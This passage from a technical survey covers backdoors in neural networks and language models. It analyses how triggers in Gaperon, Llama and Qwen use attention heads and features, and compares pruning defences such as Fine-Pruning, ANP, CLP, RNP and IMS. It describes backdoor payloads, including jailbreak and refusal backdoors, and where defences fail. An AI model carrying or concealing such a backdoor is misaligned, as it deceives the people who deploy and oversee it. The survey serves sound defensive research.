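They compared the ten highest-ranked heads from each search using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Across three model sizes and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. The expected index for random lists is below 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, lists for different languages had indices of 0.33 to 0.67, or five to eight shared heads, so a trigger's heads resemble the language heads almost as closely as two languages' heads resemble each other.

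The trigger evidently uses some of the same heads as the model's ordinary language processing, but four to seven of the top ten trigger heads are not among the top ten language heads. The method may also favour overlap, because it ranks heads by their effect on the output language and so is likely to select heads near the output, whatever started the switch. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three heads that stood out in both French searches are in the last five of its 32 layers. The trigger signal forms much earlier, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the models.

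Lasnier and colleagues also ablated the heads that appeared on both lists. This made German text harder for the model to predict after both the trigger and ordinary German text, as one would expect if the backdoor and normal German depend on the same heads. For French, the ablation had no significant effect in the two larger models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have made French a default for these models.

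### From trigger to French, stage by stage

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. They replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise, restored the original activation of one component at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned. The results suggest three phases, which differ in whether the backdoor shares components with ordinary behaviour.

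In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens at the position of the last one. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25%. Scrambling the tokens reduces every head's effect to almost zero, so the information they pass on is specific to the trigger. The heads themselves may still have other functions on other text.

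The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers, in a form unlike ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish French from English using a layer's activations. The probes correctly classified natural French at every layer, but in most of the middle and late layers they classified the triggered text as English. The signal was still there, because the switch depends on this position at every layer, as described earlier. They describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural language direction. However, they could not find a stable language direction in layers 16 to 29, so the evidence shows only that their probes did not detect the signal.

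In the last layer, the MLP block converts the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the total effect. At this layer, the probes also classify the triggered text as French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the block processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, though they did not systematically measure how much disabling the circuit would harm the model's handling of ordinary French.

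A defender who compares triggered prompts with English ones would therefore find the components that produce French as well as the backdoor. The components most likely to be specific to the trigger are in the earlier phases, where many heads each contribute a small part of the effect.

### Features that belong to the trigger

Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller units in the same model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention and MLP blocks and on the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. Their strongest results came from autoencoders trained on text enriched so that about 1% of examples contained a trigger.

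In layer 15, residual-stream, attention and MLP features could all distinguish triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text almost perfectly, but only the residual-stream features gave much control over the backdoor. In the best French run, switching off up to ten selected residual-stream features lowered the rate of French output after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the outputs were then in English. Switching off attention or MLP features lowered the French rate by at most two percentage points. Activating one residual-stream feature on prompts without a trigger produced French 89% of the time.

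The best detector in that run had an F1 score of 0.999, so it was almost never active on ordinary text. It was also the best detector of the German trigger, which suggests that it responds more to the presence of a trigger than to the choice of French. At this finer level, the backdoor seems to have a component of its own, even though its most influential heads overlap with the language heads. With autoencoders trained on the ordinary mixture, where only 0.02% of examples contained a trigger, the largest reduction in French at this layer was 38 points. Antoun and colleagues measured these reductions on triggered prompts, so it is unclear whether the features can be removed without affecting ordinary French.

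Antoun and colleagues' results for the last layer show that attribution, a common shortcut for estimating a feature's influence, can mislead. Attribution multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and researchers often use it because testing every feature by ablation is slow. Three features in the last layer ranked among the top 20 by attribution on 68% to 92% of triggered prompts. Yet switching off all three changed the rate of French from 71% to 77%, and activating them on clean prompts produced French at most 3% of the time. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of an output that had already been determined. A defender who selected components by attribution alone might mistake such traces for the backdoor.

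### Pruning dormant neurons in spiking networks

A backdoor that shares neurons with normal behaviour should survive the removal of neurons that clean inputs don't use. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) reports a result of this kind for spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses. The networks classified recordings from cameras that register each change in brightness as a separate event. The attack changed only the timing of these events, and only in training recordings that already belonged to the target class, so every label remained correct.

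The researchers ranked the neurons in the last hidden layer by their activity on clean recordings and pruned the least active first, stopping once clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. The attack success rate did not change in three of the six combinations of network and dataset, and fell by 12, 25 and 28 points in the others. These reductions varied widely between training runs. In the toy network with the shared neuron, this defence would also have no obvious neuron to prune, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equally active on clean inputs.

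Riaño and colleagues argue that a clean-label attack makes the network learn the trigger with neurons it already uses for the target class. This is plausible, but they did not measure which neurons responded to the trigger. They also did not run the same pruning test on a backdoor made with false labels, so they cannot attribute the result to the correct labels. The backdoor might instead depend on neurons that are active on clean inputs but not needed for them, or on earlier layers that they did not prune. Some attackers deliberately spread a backdoor over many neurons, but nothing in this attack explicitly encouraged the backdoor to share neurons with ordinary behaviour.

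### A few heads and a switch

The case that backdoors and ordinary behaviour use separate components rests mainly on backdoors planted by fine-tuning. SafeSeek (Yu and colleagues) makes this claim most directly, but in its own figures nearly all of the backdoor subnetwork lies inside the clean one. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earlier method, which is limited to attention heads, and tested it on the same three kinds of payload in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

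The researchers averaged each head's output at the last token over many triggered prompts, inserted this average into the model's run on a clean prompt, and measured how much more probable the payload became. Most heads had almost no effect. They then set the outputs of the 32 most influential heads, about 3% of the total, to zero.

They also added together the average outputs of those 32 heads to form a "backdoor vector". Subtracting it from the activations at one layer should suppress the payload on triggered prompts, and adding it should produce the payload on clean ones. The table shows the attack success rate in each case, as a percentage, using the layer where the vector worked best:

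| Model and backdoor | Triggered, unaltered | Triggered, 32 heads ablated | Triggered, vector subtracted | Clean, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mislabel | 100 | 10 | 2 | 48 |
| Llama, refusal | 100 | 70 | 5 | 66 |
| Llama, jailbreak | 76 | 4 | 0 | 85 |
| Qwen, mislabel | 92 | 31 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen, refusal | 100 | 91 | 25 | 48 |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 79 | 54 | 56 | 27 |

Head ablation achieved the reduction of more than 90% reported in the abstract for only two of the six combinations. The 2026 conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, still repeats that figure. The vector was more effective than head ablation, and vectors built from random heads did very little, so the chosen heads clearly carry information about the backdoor.

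Neither experiment shows that the heads play no part in ordinary behaviour. Even a small set of heads can contribute to it, and the toy network has an on-off switch even though its trigger shares a neuron with clean inputs.

Two other findings about heads have the same gap. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling a single head in the most sensitive layers lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers make certain heads attend to the text in a highly consistent pattern. The model may also need those heads to process clean inputs.

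The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes an independent reproduction that did test clean prompts. It covered the refusal backdoor in both models and used another language model to judge whether each answer was good, strange, wrong or a refusal. In Qwen, answers to clean prompts began to worsen when two heads were ablated, but attack success did not fall noticeably until four were. The model also began to refuse harmless requests that contained no trigger. This suggests that the heads also contribute to ordinary behaviour, although setting their outputs to zero may itself have disturbed the model.

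The reproduction also found that the original measure exaggerated the benefits because it counted only one exact refusal sentence. With 32 heads ablated, Llama gave that sentence on 65% of triggered prompts but still refused about 99% of them, often by writing "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". When the reproduction instead defined success as a return to good answers, the vector's benefit fell from 95% to 46% for Llama and from 75% to 28% for Qwen.

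### What might explain the difference

The disagreement is partly due to what the researchers measured. Lasnier and colleagues compared the heads behind a trigger with those behind ordinary language, while Yu and colleagues measured only how heads affect the payload. When the reproduction tested the same heads on clean prompts, the evidence for separation largely disappeared for the refusal backdoor. Nobody appears to have run this test for the other two payloads.

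How researchers corrupt the trigger matters less, at least in Gaperon. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the noise, which had often made the model produce gibberish, with common English words and repeated their main measurements. From layer 7 onwards, the results agreed to within about three percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring the last trigger position recovered 47% of the effect with common words and only 1% with noise, so the choice of corruption can change where a backdoor seems to begin.

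Whether a backdoor appears to share components with ordinary behaviour probably also depends on the size of the unit examined. In the toy network, the backdoor shares a neuron but has its own weight, and in Gaperon the heads overlap while some residual features respond almost exclusively to triggers. But these results don't isolate the effect of unit size, because Lasnier and colleagues chose heads for their effect on the output, while Antoun and colleagues chose features for how well they distinguished triggered prompts. A fair comparison would apply one selection rule to heads, neurons and features in the same model.

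There is only partial evidence on whether sharing depends on the kind of payload. A model that switches to French or refuses a request can reuse an ability it already has, whereas an arbitrary wrong label may require a new association. In Llama, ablating 32 heads worked much better against the mislabelling and jailbreak backdoors than against the refusal backdoor, but the backdoors also differed in their triggers and training data. The French and German backdoors in Gaperon are a closer comparison because both triggers are three Latin words learned in pretraining. Their heads overlapped with the language heads to a similar degree, yet in the larger models ablation affected only German. The payload can therefore change the effect of ablation without changing the measured overlap much. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful payloads reuse existing circuits in the same way.

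No one has tested whether a backdoor shares more components with ordinary behaviour when it is planted in pretraining or in fine-tuning. Pretraining could lead to more sharing because the model has time to build the trigger into its general abilities. Fine-tuning could do so because it makes small changes to a finished model, which strongly favours reusing existing components. Consistent with the second argument, the spiking networks were trained on clean data before poisoned data, and their backdoors still survived the pruning of dormant neurons. Researchers could test this by planting the same trigger and payload in one model during pretraining and in an otherwise identical clean model by fine-tuning. They could then run the same search on both and compare how far the backdoor's components overlap with those that clean inputs need.

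## Pruning defences that need only clean inputs

A defender with a model and some clean data, but no triggered inputs, cannot measure the attack success rate and so cannot train a mask to lower it. They have to guess which units carry the backdoor from how the units behave on clean inputs, or from the weights alone. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers developed four influential ways to do this, all for image classifiers, and newer methods still build on them.

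### Units that stay dormant on clean inputs

Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign networks that were active only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reasoned in *Fine-Pruning* that a defender could find such neurons without the trigger by looking for those that stay inactive on clean inputs. The defender prunes the last convolutional layer, starting with the neurons that have the lowest average activation on clean images and stopping when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as 4%. Riaño and colleagues later used this order and stopping rule to prune spiking networks. In the original toy network, the average activation on clean inputs is 0.5 for *h*₁ and *h*₂ and 0 for *h*₃, so the defender prunes *h*₃, the trigger's neuron, first.

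Pruning a real network in this order has three phases. The first neurons removed do nothing for either kind of input, so accuracy and attack success stay the same. The next neurons are activated only by the trigger, and removing them makes attack success collapse. The last neurons are ones the network uses for clean inputs, and removing them lowers accuracy. A defender without the trigger can see only this last change, so has to keep pruning until accuracy falls. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, attack success collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed.

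Fine-pruning adds a short period of retraining on clean data after the pruning. Retraining alone often fails because gradient descent changes only the weights of neurons that some training input activates, so it leaves a dormant backdoor as it was. The table shows the attack success rate after each treatment, as a percentage:

| Network and trigger | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
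|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, a pair of sunglasses | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits, a noise pattern | 77 | 13 | 44 | 2 |
| Traffic signs, a Post-it note | 99 | 35 | 92 | 29 |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign result looks worse partly because any wrong label counted as a successful attack, including ordinary mistakes on triggered signs. The theory doesn't easily explain the face result. Fine-tuning alone removed that backdoor, but it should have left the backdoor's neurons untouched if they were completely dormant on clean images. An attacker can also deliberately break this dormancy assumption, as Liu and colleagues did with a pruning-aware attack.

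### Units that cause errors when slightly changed

A neuron that detects a trigger may be inactive on clean inputs but close to becoming active. Suppose that *h*₃ in the toy network is relu(*z* − 1), where *z* is a weighted sum that equals 2 on triggered inputs and 0.9 on clean ones. The neuron still outputs 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. Increasing its weights by 40% and shrinking its bias from −1 to −0.6 raises its output on clean inputs to 1.26 − 0.6 = 0.66, which lowers the score *s* by 3.3 and puts every clean input in class B. Changing the weight of *h*₁ or *h*₂ by 40% misclassifies at most one of the four clean inputs.

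Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found a similar sensitivity in real networks. They tested ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used gradient ascent to search for changes to the neurons' weights and biases, within a fixed limit, that caused as many errors as possible on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under the same limit. The backdoored networks put most of the misclassified images in the attacker's target class, although none contained the trigger.

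Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity to train a mask. With *w* and *b* as the network's weights and biases, it minimises:

*α* *L*(*m* ⊙ *w*, *b*) + (1 − *α*) max *L*((*m* + *δ*) ⊙ *w*, (1 + *ξ*) ⊙ *b*)

Here *L* is the loss on clean images, and *m* gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1. The maximum is over the changes *δ* and *ξ*, each between −*ε* and *ε*. The first term preserves accuracy, and the second requires the masked network to withstand the worst changes within that limit. In the toy example with *ε* = 0.4, a mask value of 0 on *h*₃ limits the weighted sum to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. This is too small to overcome even the weakened bias of −0.6, so the neuron stays inactive.

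Training alternates between one step that makes *δ* and *ξ* more harmful and one that improves the mask. After 2,000 rounds, the defender prunes every neuron with a mask value below 0.2 and does no fine-tuning. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images, 1% of the training set, were enough to train the mask. Attack success fell below 1% for five of the six attacks Wu and Wang tried, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average.

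A more thorough search for harmful changes does not always help. One of the attacks, Blend, mixes a second image faintly into the photograph as its trigger. With *ε* = 0.4, increasing the search from one step to ten raised Blend's attack success after pruning from 0.5% to 31%, because so many ordinary neurons also became sensitive. With *ε* = 0.1, the same increase lowered it from 65% to 1%. A defender without the trigger cannot tell whether the extra steps are helping. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a known attack, and report that settings chosen on BadNets also worked on Blend.

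### Channels that can amplify their input most

A small trigger has a large effect on the output, so something in the network must amplify it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, search for the amplifier using only the weights. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For channel *k* in layer *l*, this constant is at most:

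‖*w*ₖ‖ · *σ*(*W*₁) · *σ*(*W*₂) ⋯ *σ*(*W*ₗ₋₁)

The spectral norm *σ*(*W*) is the largest factor by which the matrix *W* can lengthen a vector, and ‖*w*ₖ‖ is the length of the channel's weight vector. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so the defender only has to compare the channels' own weights. In a convolutional layer, Zheng and colleagues arrange each channel's weights as a matrix and use its spectral norm.

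Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) removes every channel whose norm exceeds the layer's mean by more than *u* standard deviations. If the norms in a layer have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then *u* = 3 removes every channel above 3.5. The procedure took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowered average attack success from 98.7% to 2.8% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. To check whether trigger-sensitive channels have high norms, the researchers added a known trigger to images and measured how much each channel's output changed. Most channels with extreme changes also had unusually high norms.

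CLP can find a neuron that average activation would miss. In the toy network where the trigger shares a neuron, *h*₂ = relu(*x*₂ + 5*t*) has incoming weights of length √26, or about 5.1, compared with 1 for *h*₁. CLP therefore ranks *h*₂ as most suspicious, though removing it also breaks the answer to one clean input. But in the original toy network, all three hidden neurons have incoming weights of length 1, because the amplification is in *h*₃'s outgoing weight of 5. Rewriting *h*₃ as relu(5*t*) with an outgoing weight of 1 gives the same outputs but raises the length of its incoming weights to 5. The score therefore depends partly on how the amplification is divided between layers.

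The threshold is another weak point, because a defender with no data cannot check how pruning has affected accuracy. Zheng and colleagues recommend a *u* of 3 to 4 for most networks, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9.

### Unlearning and recovery

The fourth method damages the network's normal behaviour and examines what remains. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, use 500 clean images and work in three steps:

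1. **Unlearn.** Adjust all the weights to *increase* the error on the clean images, and stop when accuracy is no better than guessing.
2. **Recover.** Freeze the damaged weights and give each filter, the set of weights that computes one channel, a mask value of 1. Then adjust these values, which must stay between 0 and 1, to reduce the error on the same images.
3. **Prune.** Return to the original network and remove the filters with the lowest mask values, as many as clean accuracy allows.

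The unlearning uses only clean images, so it mostly destroys the features that clean images need and leaves the backdoor in place. The damaged network then tends to assign every clean image to the attacker's target class. Li and colleagues think that recovery repurposes the backdoor neurons to make up for the lost features, which lowers their filters' mask values. A simpler reading is that recovery can only weaken filters, because mask values cannot rise above 1, and the most useful ones to weaken are those that push clean images towards the target class.

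Recovery has to use coarser units than unlearning. If it could adjust every weight, it would reverse the unlearning and reveal nothing. When both steps used the same unit, whether single weights or whole filters, the backdoor features hardly changed.

Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, this method, RNP, lowered average attack success from 96.3% to 5.0%, compared with 14.3% for ANP and 56.5% for fine-pruning. Removing 41 neurons lowered the BadNets attack's success rate from 100% to 0.2%. For triggers that cover the whole image, however, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% as the researchers increased the clean data from 500 images to 5,000. They suggest that longer exposure to clean images makes RNP more likely to prune clean neurons by mistake. RNP is also less effective when 1% or less of the training data is poisoned.

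### A mask whose inverse keeps the backdoor

SafeSeek trains one mask for normal behaviour and another for the backdoor, but it needs the real trigger. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, look for a similar pair of subnetworks using clean images alone. Their method, IMS, gives each channel two trainable numbers between 0 and 1. The number *a* decides which subnetwork the channel belongs to, and *r* decides how far the two subnetworks share it. A steep sigmoid function pushes *a* towards 0 or 1 to give *A*, and the two mask values are then:

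mask = *A* + *r*(1 − *A*)

inverse = (1 − *A*) + *rA*

| *A* | *r* | Mask | Inverse | Intended role of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | keeps it | drops it | normal behaviour |
| 0 | 0 | drops it | keeps it | backdoor |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | keeps it | keeps it | shared |

Without shared channels, the mask and its inverse would have to split the network into two parts, each with a working path through every layer. The mask would then have to prune far more than the backdoor.

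IMS uses optimisation to find changes to the clean images that stand in for the unknown trigger. It first trains the mask so that the masked network keeps the full network's predictions on clean images and the inverse subnetwork gives different ones. It then searches for a separate pixel change for each image that alters the full network's prediction and makes the inverse subnetwork give the same new prediction. Since the inverse lacks the channels that matter most for normal behaviour, requiring this match favours changes that act through the backdoor. IMS then updates both numbers for each channel so that the masked network gives the original prediction for the altered image.

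IMS measures agreement between two networks by multiplying their probabilities for each class and adding up the products. The total, *P*, is the chance that two labels match when one is drawn from each network's distribution. For probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), *P* is 0.74. The loss is −log *P* where the networks should agree and −log(1 − *P*) where they should not.

The optimiser is not given the target class, so Dunnett and colleagues checked afterwards which classes the altered images fell into. In most tests, more of them fell into the target class than expected by chance. Attack success was also lower when this share was higher, which supports the idea that the changes substitute for the trigger.

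The researchers ran IMS on 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate, and varied the amount of clean data. The table gives the median attack success rate and, after the slash, the median reduction in clean accuracy, both as percentages:

| Clean images per class | IMS | Fine-pruning | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 / 17.3 | 29.5 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 0.0 | 71.1 / 0.0 |
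| 10 | 4.7 / 9.8 | 6.0 / 6.2 | 25.2 / 0.0 | 80.6 / 0.0 |
| 100 | 4.2 / 6.5 | 12.4 / 0.4 | 16.7 / 0.0 | 80.6 / 0.0 |

IMS was the most effective of these methods at suppressing the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues describe its extra loss of accuracy as marginal, but 17.3% is a large loss. RNP's zeros mean little because it usually left the backdoor working. With 100 images per class, the fine-tuning method FT-SAM did better than IMS on both measures, with 3.3% attack success and no median loss of accuracy. IMS has a clearer advantage over fine-tuning when data are scarce: with two or ten images per class, it was better at restoring the *correct* label to triggered images, which a low attack success rate does not guarantee.

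### How uneven the results are

Tests by researchers who did not invent these defences give a less flattering picture. Xu and Koffas ran the four older methods on backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning had 5% of the training data, ANP and RNP had 1%, and CLP had none. The table covers six of the attacks and gives attack success, then clean accuracy, as percentages:

| Attack and trigger | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
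|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a fixed patch | 100 / 93.1 | 71.7 / 92.4 | 1.1 / 91.6 | 49.0 / 89.0 | 13.8 / 84.0 |
| Blend, a faint second image | 100 / 94.4 | 100 / 93.1 | 0.3 / 93.6 | 0.5 / 90.3 | 58.0 / 94.6 |
| WaNet, a slight warping | 99.4 / 93.6 | 4.6 / 93.0 | 0.5 / 91.1 | 2.1 / 91.5 | 3.2 / 92.9 |
| IAD, a different trigger for each image | 97.1 / 92.9 | 1.2 / 92.0 | 0.7 / 92.8 | 0.7 / 92.2 | 0.4 / 92.7 |
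| LC, clean-label | 100 / 94.3 | 93.6 / 92.2 | 24.4 / 91.0 | 0.4 / 91.0 | 33.6 / 82.7 |
| Narcissus, clean-label | 99.6 / 93.6 | 96.5 / 93.5 | 49.2 / 89.8 | 97.8 / 93.2 | 94.6 / 91.1 |

No single defence worked best in every case. CLP almost eliminated the LC backdoor, but BadNets still worked half the time and Narcissus was unaffected. Fine-pruning did worst overall despite having the most data, which Xu and Koffas attribute to its use of an ordinary pruning rule not designed for backdoors. The subtle warping trigger was easier to remove than the conspicuous patch. Xu and Koffas suggest that an attack that barely changes the pixels has to produce a stronger signal inside the network, where a defence can find it. They also designed an attack that avoids conspicuous signals in the weights.

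The same defence can give very different results against the same attack. After fine-pruning, the BadNets attack succeeded 3% of the time in tests by Zheng and colleagues, 5% in those by Wu and Wang, 15% in those by Li and colleagues and 72% in those by Xu and Koffas. All four used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. For CLP, the attack success rates were 1.4% in its inventors' main test and 49% in the later comparison. Xu and Koffas poisoned 5% of the training data, but Zheng and colleagues also tried that rate and got 6.4%, so the poisoning rate alone does not explain the gap. The remaining differences probably come from how each group trained the networks and set up the defence. A defender without the trigger therefore cannot rely on a published success rate, even for a well-studied attack and network.

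### Pruning transformers

These methods were designed for the channels of convolutional networks, and there is less evidence about how well they work on transformers. Dunnett and colleagues adapted IMS to a vision transformer for traffic-sign classification by masking dimensions of the model's internal activations. The median attack success rate was then below 7% for two attacks, but between 67% and 73% for a third that uses a different trigger for each image.

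*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) applies pruning to text by removing attention heads from BERT, a comparatively small language model, used here to classify sentences as positive or negative. One backdoor's trigger was a subordinate clause at the start of the sentence, and the other's was the writing style of the Bible or of poetry. Both triggers made the model label negative sentences as positive.

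They tried six ways of choosing heads. The simplest scores each head by how strongly the loss on clean data responds to changes in one of the head's weight matrices:

*I*ₕ = Σ ‖∂*L* / ∂*W*ₕ‖

The sum is over batches of clean examples, and *W*ₕ is the matrix that computes the head's "keys", which help determine where it attends. A low score means small changes to the head hardly affect clean performance. The defender removes the lowest-scoring heads a few at a time until validation accuracy falls below 85%, restores the most important heads from the last batch, and fine-tunes the pruned model on clean data. The other strategies choose heads by variance or uncertainty, remove heads at random to build several models, add penalties that encourage sparsity, or use reinforcement learning. This last strategy usually removes the head with the lowest variance and occasionally a random one.

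The table shows the percentage of triggered negative sentences that the model labelled positive, followed by clean accuracy:

| Method | Grammatical trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7 / 91.9 | 35.4 / 92.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4 / 91.5 | 28.2 / 91.3 |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.7 / 91.6 | 30.3 / 91.3 |
| Reinforcement-learning pruning | 35.5 / 92.7 | 28.1 / 92.8 |

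Pruning helped, but fine-tuning with a higher learning rate achieved nearly all of the same improvement. The best pruning method beat it by 1.6 points for the grammatical trigger and 0.1 for the style trigger, while results with the higher learning rate varied by nearly four points between runs. The best strategy also differed between triggers, so a defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell which one to use. Chapagain and colleagues do not report an error rate for a never-poisoned classifier on the same rewritten sentences, so some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the backdoor.

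### Measuring the cost on a model that was never poisoned

Clean accuracy needs a similar comparison. Researchers usually measure how much accuracy a backdoored network loses when a defence is applied, but some of that loss would occur even without a backdoor. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained a "twin" for each backdoored network, using the same training recipe and random seed but almost no poisoned data, and ran the same defence on both. They call the twin's accuracy loss the tare, after the container weight that a scale subtracts. The software they used does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins were trained on up to ten poisoned images. They accepted a twin only if attack success stayed below 5%.

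Against the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning appeared to raise the backdoored networks' accuracy by 0.2 percentage points but lowered their twins' accuracy by 1.05. ANP lowered accuracy by 6.5 points in the backdoored networks and 2.5 in the twins, and fine-tuning lowered it by 1.0 and 0.1 respectively. The difference between the two figures for each defence does not reliably measure the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, because the backdoored networks started out about two points less accurate than their twins, and a lower starting point can itself change how much accuracy a defence removes. Xu and colleagues therefore report both figures without correcting either.

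They found an example of this in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for attacks and defences. Training normally takes smaller steps towards the end so that the network can converge. For three attacks, including WaNet, the benchmark scheduled the first reduction for the hundredth pass through the data, but training lasted only 100 passes. The steps therefore never shrank, and the defences were applied to undertrained networks. Any defence that included fine-tuning completed some of the missing training, so it seemed to remove the backdoor and improve accuracy at the same time.

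To isolate the cause, Xu and colleagues swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets and ran fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related method on the twins. The WaNet twins gained 1.84 points on average with their original schedule but lost 0.78 with the normal one. For BadNets, the average went from a loss of 0.50 to a gain of 2.08 after the swap. The apparent benefit therefore came from the schedule, since it appeared in networks with no working backdoor to remove. Of the 48 defence papers that the researchers read in full, two used these undertrained networks to support a claim that the defence did not reduce accuracy.

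The accuracy lost to pruning also depends on how much clean data the defender has. On a network without a backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.8 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points with all of it. ANP's published accuracy loss relies on a pruning threshold that the benchmark chooses by looking at attack success on test images, which a real defender could not measure without the trigger. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that did not depend on attack success, ANP's accuracy loss on the BadNets twins rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points.

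The twin's loss matters most to someone who is not sure that their model has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is *p*, the expected cost of a defence is:

(1 − *p*) × cost on a clean model + *p* × cost on a backdoored model

With a 5% chance of a backdoor and the benchmark's figures for ANP, this is 0.95 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 6.5, or 2.7 points. About 2.4 of those points come from the case where the model has no backdoor.

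### What the pruned units reveal

ANP also removed neurons from the twins, which had no backdoor, and this made them less accurate. A list of pruned units therefore does not show that a model had a backdoor. The defender also cannot confirm one by checking whether pruning lowers the attack success rate, because measuring that rate requires the trigger. IMS results are ambiguous for a similar reason. IMS trains the inverse mask to give wrong answers on clean images, and it could probably find channels that do this in any classifier.

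Some of the intermediate results are more informative. The network that RNP damages by unlearning tends to favour the attacker's target class, and so does a network under ANP's harmful perturbations. Li and colleagues also found that trigger inversion reconstructed the trigger better from the unlearned network than from the original. But the clean network that Wu and Wang tested also favoured one class when perturbed, though less strongly. A defender would need to know how strongly clean networks of the same design favour one class before treating such a preference as evidence of a backdoor.

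Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, try to detect the backdoor as well as remove it. They measure how closely the size of each filter's weights matches its importance for clean images, both before and after an unlearning step. In a clean network this relationship should persist, because unlearning shrinks all the useful filters at a similar rate. In a backdoored network the relationship should weaken, because the backdoor's filters stay large without contributing to clean accuracy. They report that the method is competitive with other detectors. They also found that some filters contribute to both the backdoor and normal behaviour, so even a correct list of pruned filters would not separate the two.

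These defences don't reveal what the trigger looks like or how the network recognises it. Successful pruning also makes both harder to discover later, because the pruned network no longer responds to triggered images. A defender who may want to investigate should therefore keep a copy of the original network.

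## Pruning an image classifier until only the backdoor remains

The defences in the previous section prune the units that seem to carry a backdoor and try to keep everything else. Extreme pruning instead removes so many weights that normal behaviour collapses, in the hope that the backdoor remains. The defender can then examine the remaining network to find out which class the attacker chose and roughly what the trigger looks like. *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach for image classifiers with an unknown trigger. It calls the remaining network a "winning Trojan ticket", after the winning tickets of the lottery ticket hypothesis.

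The defender needs the training set, which may be poisoned, but no clean images and no knowledge of the attack. The method has four steps:

1. **Prune.** Train the network, remove the 20% of weights closest to zero, return the others to their values from early in training, and train again. Repeat this many times.
2. **Fine-tune.** At each level of sparsity, copy the pruned network and train the copy for ten steps on the same data.
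3. **Score.** Compare the two copies using a "trojan score", and select the sparsity at which the score is highest.
4. **Invert.** Search the selected network for a trigger for every class. The class with the smallest trigger is the suspected target.

### Choosing the sparsity

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so about 0.05% are left after 34 rounds. Up to 90% sparsity, the pruned networks kept both their clean accuracy and their attack success rate. Above 99%, clean accuracy fell further than attack success. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a coloured patch as the trigger, the network with 0.05% of its weights had an attack success rate of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

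A defender without the trigger cannot see the attack success rate, so Chen and colleagues look for another sign of this point. They use the idea of an error barrier between two networks. Averaging the weights of two networks with the same structure gives a third network, and changing the proportions gives a path from one to the other. If error rises sharply along the path, a barrier separates the networks. With *E* as the error on the training set, *φ*₁ as the pruned network and *φ*₂ as its fine-tuned copy, the trojan score is:

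max *E*(*αφ*₁ + (1 − *α*)*φ*₂) − [*E*(*φ*₁) + *E*(*φ*₂)] / 2

The maximum is over all proportions *α* from 0 to 1. If the pruned network has an error of 88%, its copy 60% and the worst mixture 90%, the score is 90 − (88 + 60)/2 = 16 percentage points. Chen and colleagues expect a score near zero if there is no backdoor, because ten steps of training should then change little. In their experiments, the score generally peaked at the trojan ticket.

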